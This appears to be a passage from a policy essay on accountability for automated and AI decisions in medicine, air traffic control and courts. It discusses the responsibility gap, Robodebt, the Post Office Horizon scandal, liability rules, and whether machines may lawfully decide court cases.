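Institutions can also test reviewers by planting known errors in their work, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans. This measures *m* directly and gives reviewers errors to find. A precise estimate takes many test cases. If a reviewer missed 12 of 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so a hospital would have to combine results across many staff or many months. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are tests, and revealing each one straight after they respond, should prevent most of that loss of trust. The software must remove every planted error that a reviewer misses before it reaches a patient.

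## Accountability for machine decisions

A reviewer who misses a machine's error may later have to explain how she missed it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its decisions to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For example, a surgeon may answer to a disciplinary tribunal, or a minister to a parliament. Consequences don't have to follow every time, but they have to be possible.

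Accountability, the obligation to explain decisions and answer questions about them, is easy to confuse with moral responsibility, legal liability and technical transparency. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame or praise. A surgeon whose patient dies despite excellent care deserves no blame, but she may still have to explain the death to a coroner. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a hospital's insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong. Technical transparency means that outsiders can see how a system works, but a court could publish all its software without having to answer questions about it.

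An AI system can't be the actor in Bovens's sense. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but it has no licence, salary or liberty to lose. An IBM slide from 1979, reproduced in Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, is less strict. Engineers can retrain or switch off a model that causes harm, but that prospect doesn't make the model careful beforehand, whereas a doctor might take more care for fear of losing a licence. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the system. The same is true of autopilots, as DeBardeleben accepts, so it is no reason to ban AI from making decisions. But fear of liability can prevent harm only if it leads an organisation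 to install controls before the system acts.

Bovens lists five kinds of forum that can hold someone to account: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. If a hospital replaces a doctor's decision with software that acts alone, the hospital can still have to answer to a court, an auditor or a minister. But the professional forum mostly disappears, because medical tribunals judge doctors and have no power to discipline software.

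### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody is fairly responsible. The argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible when it works as described and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
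3. Nobody has enough control over a machine that learns, because its behaviour comes partly from its experience and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it.
4. Often no human expert can supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information, or works where there are no experts.
5. Society can't do without such machines.

One of Matthias's examples is software that screens for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its developers tuned it to miss very few cancers, which also makes it raise more false alarms. If it wrongly identifies a healthy man as having cancer, the developers can say that they chose the less dangerous kind of error, and there was no pathologist to check the result.

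The first premise is plausible for blame but too strict for accountability. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and drive off. He owes the parents an account of what happened. Kiener argues that anyone who helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against owes a similar account. After an accident with an AI system, a great many people could therefore be answerable, including its engineers, testers, regulators and users. Kiener admits that having so many answerable people is hard to handle in practice, since a bereaved family could hear a dozen honest accounts of work done properly and still not know why their child died.

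The third premise is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Developers usually freeze medical software before selling it, so a hospital can test the version it will use. The hospital still can't predict each mistake, but it can estimate how many there will be. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss this statistical knowledge, which he does in a footnote because it doesn't guarantee that the machine won't err. A clinic that uses LumineticsCore can know roughly how often the software misses eye disease, and can reasonably be expected to justify accepting that rate. Hospitals already answer for the known side effects of drugs without knowing which patients will suffer them.

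Whether the other premises hold depends on the service. A judge, unlike an air traffic controller, has time to check a machine's output. Courts also do not have to use a machine that nobody can supervise, because they can appoint more judges, though that costs money.

A popular reply to Matthias is that using the system is a human decision. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that whoever starts an AI system makes the last human choice leading to the harm, so humans still have control and can still be blamed. But the person who starts it may be a nurse who had no say in buying it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that choosing a machine doesn't make someone legally responsible for everything it does, because legal responsibility also depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. The reply is stronger when applied to the people who chose the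 task, saw the test results and decided how much freedom to give the system. They can explain those choices even if nobody can explain a particular output.

The remaining gap is harm that occurs even though those people chose carefully. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. An injured patient could receive money this way, though she might still want someone to be angry with. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling large technology companies and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This problem is much more practical than the one in the original paper, and probably more important.

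### Many hands and the nearest operator

Suppose a dosing system harms a patient. A regulator approved it, a company trained it, a committee bought it, a technician set its alert threshold, and a doctor clicked "accept". Each can truthfully say that the others' choices mattered. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it: hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for everyone, or judge each person by their own contribution.

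Holding the organisation itself responsible is the quickest option and usually the best way to get compensation. Judging individuals is fairer, but it requires a record of who decided what. Holding any member responsible for what the group did is rarely fair outside small groups such as a cabinet, because it treats a junior statistician the same as a director who ordered a fraud.

Without good records, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers, except that the person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. The paper's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made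 the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core and managers had let a known problem with clogged filters continue for weeks.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one, leaving her alone to monitor a car that seldom required her to intervene. A moral crumple zone can therefore exist even when the operator made a mistake, if the people who designed her job don't also have to explain their decisions.

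When a doctor signs 60 machine-written prescriptions an hour, the hospital can cite her signature as proof that she made the final decision.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, checked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. It averaged the annual total to make the comparison, according to Information Age.

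Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job. She correctly reports no income from January to June and receives unemployment benefit. Robodebt spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she was out of work. It then records that she hid income and owes the benefit back. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, but people who claim benefits often move in and out of work.

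According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the system then sent a debt notice without human oversight. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies. Now the woman had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

Officials had plenty of warning. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. A tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite these decisions and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The government did not appeal against the tribunal's rulings, so no higher court could set a precedent, and the government could correct one person's debt while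 still sending notices to everybody else. Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, about the early legal advice. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

In Bovens's model, the tribunal could question the department and judge its conduct, but only case by case and with no consequences for the scheme. That changed in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

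By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Some people killed themselves after receiving notices, and their mothers gave evidence to the royal commission that followed.

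Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. She called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and, in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), wrote that officials had taken remarkably little interest in whether it was lawful. In a sealed chapter, described in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), she referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 a separate investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the service's code of conduct, but it couldn't punish those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed its decision in 2025.

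Victims were offered money before they were given explanations. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, but most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. Holmes thought a new compensation scheme would be too complex and, as SBS reports, preferred higher welfare payments for everyone. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

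### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu, in British branches. Many branches belong to sub-postmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for certain losses. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office demanded the difference. Some sub-postmasters emptied their savings or borrowed from relatives to pay for losses that had never happened.

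The Post Office could also bring its own prosecutions. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office had prosecuted around 700 of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. Seema Misra told her jury in 2010 that the system was at fault, but the jury convicted her and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

The law of evidence made it very hard for defendants to prove that a computer was at fault. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome and of little use. Courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but a defendant who blamed the computer first had to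 find some evidence of a fault.

This is reasonable for a shop's till, which the person challenging its record can usually examine. A sub-postmaster couldn't examine Horizon. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely, but defendants didn't get this information. The Post Office often didn't obtain the detailed transaction records from Fujitsu. Many sub-postmasters remember its helpline telling them that nobody else was having trouble, so each thought she was the only one.

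In 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters sued together, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for about £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. It covers the harm to victims and their compensation. He found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. By then the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation, but Williams criticised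 the delays and the complexity of the schemes. A later part of the report will address who was to blame.

Robodebt applied one arithmetic rule and Horizon was conventional accounting software, so neither case shows how often a trained model would be wrong. They are better evidence of how institutions behave. Neither case involved the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes, because people understood the faults and had the power to act on them. Accountability still failed for years because the institutions treated the computer's output as true and made the people they accused prove otherwise. An authority could easily do the same with an AI system, particularly one that outperforms its staff on tests.

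AI could make a scandal like Robodebt harder to expose. Anyone who knew that Robodebt averaged incomes could work out by hand why it was wrong, and the same flaw affected everyone, so victims could sue as a group. A model's errors might follow no obvious pattern, and complaints from 400 victims could seem unrelated. On the other hand, a well-designed AI system might do less damage than Robodebt, since it could detect that someone had changed jobs and ask for a payslip.

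### A judge accused of using AI

T. Matthew Phillips, who was involved in a family case in Nevada, sued the judge, Mari Parlade, for allegedly relying wholly on AI to decide it. American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a judge who delegates the entire decision isn't performing a judicial act and is acting without any jurisdiction.

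On 12 August 2026 a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments and dismissed the case permanently. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, sets out the four questions courts ask: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute concerns a case before that judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official role. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is plainly a normal judicial function. The test depends on the kind of act, regardless of how much thought went into it.

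The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Berman points out that nothing in it supports the claim that Parlade used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that Navarro also did not decide whether a judge may use AI this way. Phillips represented himself, and lawyers might have tested the argument harder. Other courts also don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

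Judicial immunity has a sensible purpose, because half the people who go to court lose and many would sue the judge if they could. A higher court can still overturn the decision, and a disciplinary body can still punish or remove the judge. But both would need to know that the judge had used AI, and the losing party may have no way to find out.

### Who pays when the system is wrong

The answer differs a good deal between the three services, and also between countries.

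| | Clinic | Air traffic control | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | The hospital's or doctor's insurer, sometimes the manufacturer | The airline first, then perhaps the state or the control company | Usually nobody |
| What a claimant must show | Careless treatment or a defective product, and that it caused the harm | Little against the airline up to a limit, usually negligence against the state | An error serious enough for an appeal |
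| Effect of letting AI act alone | No doctor's decision to examine, so the claim shifts to the product and the hospital's choice of it | No controller's mistake to point to | The stated reasons may not be what produced the result |

When AI only advises a doctor, an injured patient would normally sue the doctor or hospital for negligence. The doctor risks liability both for following a bad suggestion and for overriding a good one. The American Medical Association thinks the developer of software that acts alone should accept liability and carry insurance, as the company behind LumineticsCore does. The party best able to fix a fault then pays for the harm it causes. Utah's agreement not to enforce certain prescribing rules against Doctronic doesn't by itself prevent an injured patient from suing the company.

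A treaty requires airlines to pay proven losses from a crash on an international flight, up to roughly $200,000 per passenger, whether or not they were at fault. Families can therefore get some money without needing to understand any software involved. Recovering more from whoever controlled the airspace is harder. After the Überlingen collision, a German court held Germany liable for the Swiss controllers' errors because Germany had never validly delegated the airspace to their company.

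In the United States, families can sue the government for an air traffic controller's negligence, but the law that allows this covers only the wrongful acts of government employees. It excludes contractors and protects officials' policy choices. If an AI agent acting alone gave a fatal instruction, the victim's family would have to show that a government employee had been careless, and the government could argue that the decision to use the agent was a protected policy choice. No court has decided such a case. If the government won, Congress could close the gap in liability that its law had created.

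Compensation is hardest to get for errors in court decisions. A successful appeal changes the result but doesn't compensate a parent for the months she spent without her child. A litigant might try to sue the company that supplied the software, since it isn't a judge, but the company would probably reply that the judge was free to ignore the software's draft.

### Records a claimant would need

Someone harmed by a system's decision would need to know which version was running, what information it received, what it produced, and what the person in charge saw and did. Knowing how long that person spent on the case would also help. A court could learn much more from a log showing that a doctor approved a prescription in two seconds than from her signature. The Post Office Horizon case shows that a claimant also needs the supplier's list of known faults and any complaints from other users.

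Explanations are harder to get than logs. Nobody may be able to say why a trained model suggested a particular dose, but an expert could run the same version again without the patient's kidney test and see whether the dose changed. This is possible only if the supplier has kept the old version. A model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence, because it may not describe what produced the output. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor, so a separate program should keep the log. The hospital, however, can always explain why it trusted the system with this task and what tests of the system it had seen.

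From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Judges will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, to presume that its product was defective. They will also be able to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one. This is nearly the reverse of the presumption that hurt the sub-postmasters, which was that computers work correctly. The rules cover newly marketed products and harms such as injury and property damage, so they could help a patient but not someone who lost a custody case.

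Of the three services, air traffic control already keeps the best records. It records radar and radio, and independent investigators study the recordings. They aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame, and American courts can't use their official conclusions in a claim for damages. This separation encourages people to speak honestly, but a family may have a very good explanation of a crash and still have to prove its case in court.

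Court users have the least access to evidence, because judges' deliberations are confidential. A litigant who suspected that a machine had decided her case would need the draft judgment, the instructions that produced it and the judge's changes, but she would probably have no right to see any of them.

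## The authority to decide a court case

Being able to decide a case correctly is different from having the authority to decide it. A law professor might predict the outcomes of appeals better than the judges who hear them, but her opinion isn't legally binding. Judges get their authority from being appointed under the law, and a defective appointment can make a trial unfair even if the verdict is correct. Even a complete record of how an AI system reached a judgment wouldn't show that the system had the right to give one.

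In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found that Iceland had violated the fair trial rights of Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson, who had admitted driving offences. The justice minister had broken the rules when appointing one of the appeal judges who upheld his conviction. The court didn't need to find that this judge was incompetent or had decided the case wrongly.

### Legal limits on machine decisions

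The court was applying Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles anyone facing a criminal charge or a dispute over their civil rights to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law".

A parliament could meet the "established by law" requirement by passing a statute that gives a system the power to decide certain cases. A judge who quietly let a chatbot decide would be acting without such a statute. Independence is harder to secure, because whoever controls the software could change the outcome of thousands of cases by changing a setting. The word "tribunal" may also be an obstacle, because the court in the Icelandic case described a tribunal as made up of judges chosen on merit, though it wasn't thinking about machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was Master of the Rolls (the head of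 civil justice in England and Wales) until late 2026, calls whether a machine could ever qualify a "massively difficult question", and no court appears to have answered it.

There are two established ways around the problem. People can freely waive their Article 6 rights, as they do when they choose arbitration. An official who isn't an independent tribunal can also make the first decision without anyone's consent, provided that there is a usable appeal to a proper court. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European court accepted the second approach for minor traffic offences. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, relied on both ideas in a November speech about AI.

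Data protection law also limits automated decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, including when the person explicitly consents or when a law with safeguards authorises the decision. Britain loosened its version in 2025, so most automated decisions are now lawful if people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

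These rules cover decisions made "solely" by automated means. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review therefore helps determine whether they apply. A signature from someone who hasn't read the file shouldn't count as review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Litigants could make the same argument about a court whose judges nearly always sign the AI's draft.

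The leading American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, but he couldn't see how the answers were weighted because the company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

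The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. It allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each score to come with written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had found signs of racial bias. These limits are sensible but hard to enforce, because a judge who has read "high risk" can't forget it and can usually find another reason for the sentence she has in mind.

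### How far senior judges would go

Vos thinks economics will make machine decisions inevitable in routine cases. He expects programs to decide many of these cases as reliably as judges do, at first only when the parties agree. But he considers a court judgment different from other official decisions, because a court is a person's last chance to challenge them, for example when the government uses AI to set a pension. He would therefore require fully informed consent and new legislation, and he expects human judges to keep the final appeals about basic rights. He also predicts that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic", but people who agree automatically probably haven't thought about what they are giving up, so their consent may not be fully informed.

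In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, calls the choice between judges and machines a "democratic question". He thinks it isn't for judges to settle, since the public pays for the courts and has to live with their decisions. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if they could lose their liberty, their home, access to their children or all their money. He expects these preferences to change over time.

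Briggs is right that judges have an interest in whether machines decide cases. But a majority could easily vote to give machine decisions to people it doesn't much care about, such as benefit claimants, while keeping human judges for itself. An elected government ran Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering alleged welfare debts. Article 6 exists partly to stop majorities from treating people this way.

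The English judiciary's current policy is stricter. Sir Colin Birss, who succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls, issued a position statement in October 2026. Under it, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning, according to Legal Cheek. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools and must review, verify and approve every AI output they use. Vos was talking about what Parliament might one day allow, so the policy doesn't contradict him.

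In his November speech, Sales was open to experiments with AI in low-value civil disputes, and suggested that AI could make first decisions in regulatory, planning or welfare cases if a human court could review those decisions. He considered serious criminal cases "a very different matter". Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, opposes letting AI judge any case but accepts its use for managing information, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

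British judges mostly sort cases by how much is at stake, while courts elsewhere have looked at which part of the judge's work AI would do. India's draft court regulations of June 2026 would bar AI from assessing bail risk or credibility. The Gujarat High Court already prohibits using it to draft orders or sentence people, according to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*. In the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), the chief justice finds the case for AI strongest when it gathers information, weaker when it analyses material or proposes an outcome, and weakest when it writes the court's reasons.

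The two approaches can give different answers for the same dispute. If the buyer of the kettle says it arrived broken and the seller says the buyer dropped it, little money is at stake, but the case depends entirely on who is telling the truth. A limit based on value would let a machine decide it, but a ban on credibility assessments wouldn't.

Every rule that keeps a judge in charge depends on her having time to do the job. Vos himself doubts that she will. In a lecture quoted in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), he said that economic and time pressures will lead a judge presented with 1,000 decisions to approve them. Briggs cites a study that found Brazilian judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day, which leaves less than an hour for each. He asks whether litigants would still be getting a human judge if software planned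 and drafted everything and the judge only reviewed it.

### Rulings that cited invented cases

Some judges have already signed rulings without checking them properly. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, the trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, probably with AI. The wife pointed out the false citations on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. Also in 2025, an Indian tax tribunal had to withdraw a ruling from late December 2024 that cited several non-existent judgments.

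Two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings in July 2025. Neals's opinion contained made-up quotations, and Wingate's order named people who weren't parties to the case. The judges later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate's order. Both rulings had gone out before the usual checks.

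These are a handful of rulings among millions, so they don't show how often judges miss such errors. But an invented case is one of the easiest mistakes to find, and a judge who misses one could plausibly also miss the software's misreading of a real case.

Opposing lawyers usually provide a safeguard. Prince's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* describes an English case, *Ayinde v. Haringey*, in which the invented citations were in a party's submissions, where the opponent and the judge could catch them before a ruling. When the false citation is in the judgment itself, the losing party has to find it and appeal, and someone without a lawyer in a dispute over a kettle probably wouldn't know where to look.

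### The argument for machine decisions in small disputes

The best case for giving a machine real authority concerns small civil disputes. It has four premises:

1. Many people with good claims never get a hearing because it costs too much.
2. A machine can decide simple disputes cheaply and consistently.
3. Both parties consent to the machine.
4. Anyone unhappy with the result can appeal to a human judge.

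If all four are true, people who now get nothing would get a decision, and nobody would lose access to a judge.

The premise about cost is well supported. In *The Vanishing Court*, Meagher describes suing an English retailer over a television that showed no picture. Starting the claim cost £455 and the trial would cost another £346. The fees came to a quarter of the television's price. The hearing would last 90 minutes, but both sides had to be available all day. At least 59% of civil cases in the County Court between July and September 2025 had a party without a lawyer.

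Briggs says the civil courts used to make an annual surplus of about £100 million, which could have paid for more judges, and that the pandemic eliminated it. High costs are not automatically a reason to use machines, because a simpler tribunal with human judges and low fees would also help Meagher, if taxpayers were willing to fund it.

Vos's main example on consistency is compensation for injuries, which he thinks a machine could calculate from earlier awards. In experiments, language models have also applied clear rules more consistently than judges. But courts sometimes need to depart from earlier decisions. In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer from a bottle that reportedly contained a decomposing snail, and sued the manufacturer. Scottish judges soon rejected similar claims over mice in ginger beer, so a system built to follow precedent would probably have dismissed hers. She won in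 the House of Lords in 1932, and the ruling became the foundation of the modern law of negligence.

Injury awards could stop changing in the same way. If nearly every claimant used the machine, judges would make few new awards for it to learn from, and any injury that courts undervalue today would stay undervalued. A court could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of claims to human judges and publishing their decisions. That would be safer than relying on the machine to identify unusual claims.

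Consistent rules also leave little room for mercy. Suppose a tenant owes £900 because she spent two months in hospital. Even if the law clearly says she owes it, a judge might give her a year to pay. Programmers could add a rule for illness, but they can't list every good reason for leniency in advance. But judges may show mercy only to people they find sympathetic, whereas a written rule would treat a shy tenant the same as a charming one.

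Consent is the weakest premise. Vos says in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* that an injured person might prefer an AI's decision to waiting two years for a similar one from a judge. But this choice becomes less free as the wait gets longer, and the government largely controls the wait by deciding how many judges to pay for.

In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), prosecutors accused a butcher of overcharging for pork. He could pay 10,000 francs to settle or have his shop closed until the trial. He paid, and the European Court of Human Rights held that he hadn't freely given up his right to a court. A long wait for a human judge puts much less pressure on someone than closing their shop, so the case doesn't make consent to an AI judge invalid just because the person wanted to avoid the wait. But Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also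 guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, and a state that fails to provide one shouldn't be able to fix the breach by offering an AI judge.

Fees could also push people towards software. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees of up to £1,200 after claims had fallen by about two-thirds. A government that kept human hearings expensive for this purpose might face a similar legal challenge.

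A voluntary scheme also requires both sides to agree, and someone who owes money and benefits from delay has good reason to refuse a five-minute decision. The scheme would therefore leave out many of the people it is meant to help, and its supporters would soon want to make it compulsory.

The right to appeal, which is meant to make up for these weaknesses, helps only people who use it. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. If one in ten of the 500 people it wronged appeals and wins, judges correct 50 errors and 450 remain. The court could then report that judges overturned only 0.5% of the machine's decisions, a tenth of its true error rate. Making appeals free and easy would catch more errors, but if half of the losing parties appealed, judges would have to hear 5,000 cases and much of the saving would disappear.

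Supporters can reply that the alternative to a public machine decision may be a company's private system rather than a human judge. Vos says eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. Lord Pentland, Scotland's most senior judge, thinks most civil disputes might one day bypass the courts, according to LBC's *AI is ‘entering the courtroom to stay’*. A public system with published error rates and a right of appeal would probably be fairer than a company's private one. This is a good reason to try machine decisions in small cases, but not to make them compulsory.

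### Whether people think it is fair

People may obey a court partly because they think it treated them fairly, so researchers have tested how fair people think AI judges are. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of imaginary proceedings about a consumer refund, bail and a criminal sentence. The proceedings varied in whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether the affected person got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand.

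Participants generally rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. A hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap, and an AI that offered both could seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. This is relevant to courts that decide small claims on paper, because some of their users now get neither a hearing nor much of an explanation.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) found that people saw algorithmic judges as cheaper and faster but trusted human judges more. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complicated cases. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) studied policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People rated officials who used a machine's prediction but stayed heavily involved as the fairest, and machines that decided alone as the least fair.

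Participants in these studies read about someone else's case, and a person who has just lost her own might react differently. The studies also measured whether a process seems fair rather than whether it is. A hearing could make a litigant feel better even if nothing she said affected the result, and a court could win public trust by advertising human involvement that consists only of a quick signature.

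### Doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate, that people need to take part and hear reasons, that the state should treat each person as an individual, and that machine decisions cause wider harm to society. He concludes that none of them supports such a right. Humans make many errors and often can't explain their own decisions accurately, and a machine can sometimes take more of a person's circumstances into account than a rushed official does.

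Huq would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is well calibrated in the narrow statistical sense if, for instance, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq also wants the right to address privacy and discrimination.

His argument works well for predictions, which someone can later check, but less well for questions such as what a contract means, where nobody has known answers to calibrate the machine against. People also want more from a court than accuracy. Ástráðsson had a valid complaint about his judge even though the verdict was probably correct.

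### A parking fine, a custody dispute and a bail hearing

Parking fines are good candidates for machine decisions. The evidence is mostly photographs, times and signs, and the council can refund a driver fined by mistake. Under *Öztürk*, a state might not need drivers' consent, as long as they could challenge the decision before a proper tribunal. But the council keeps the fines, so it shouldn't run the system.

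The argument about cost is weaker here than it looks, because drivers in England can already appeal against a council's fine to an independent adjudicator for free. But councils usually halve the fine for people who pay within 14 days, so a driver who takes an appeal to the adjudicator and loses normally pays double. A free machine decision within those 14 days would remove the pressure to pay rather than appeal. The machine could pass a case to a person if the driver said she had stopped because her passenger was having a seizure.

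Even an accurate AI system shouldn't decide a custody dispute, because the child can't consent to it. The parents might agree, but the child has the most to lose. Courts generally have to decide according to the child's best interests, a deliberately flexible standard that depends on things like how frightened a child seems around one parent. Software could still help with tasks such as calculating child support from a formula, since the parents can check the arithmetic.

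Bail hearings are a harder case because both the evidence for using machines and the legal objections to it are stronger. Angelova and colleagues found that an algorithm ranked defendants by risk better than nine in ten judges, so a good system might let a court jail fewer people without increasing crime. Huq's argument is strong here, because a defendant who stays in jail because of a judge's bad guess gains nothing from the judge being human.

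But someone in a police cell can't easily give free consent to anything that might get him out sooner. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights also requires the authorities to bring an arrested person promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed England's criminal courts, warns against predictive tools because they may be biased, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026). Even if a prediction is accurate, someone must still decide how much risk justifies locking up a person whom no court has convicted.

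One compromise is to let software release people but never detain them. Kentucky has used risk scores to release some people charged with minor offences before a judge sees them, while everyone else still gets a hearing. The software could still release someone who goes on to hurt another person, and the victim wouldn't have consented to that risk, which is a good reason to limit such a scheme to minor charges.

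## Fallback and the loss of skill

Fallback is the way a service keeps running, usually at lower capacity, when its automated system stops. Any service that relies on such a system needs a fallback plan, because it determines what happens to patients, passengers or litigants during a failure. Even a reliable system that fails once in ten years can be dangerous if nothing can replace it while it is down.

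If *f* is the share of normal capacity that the fallback provides, then:

lost work per year = failures per year × hours per failure × (1 − *f*)

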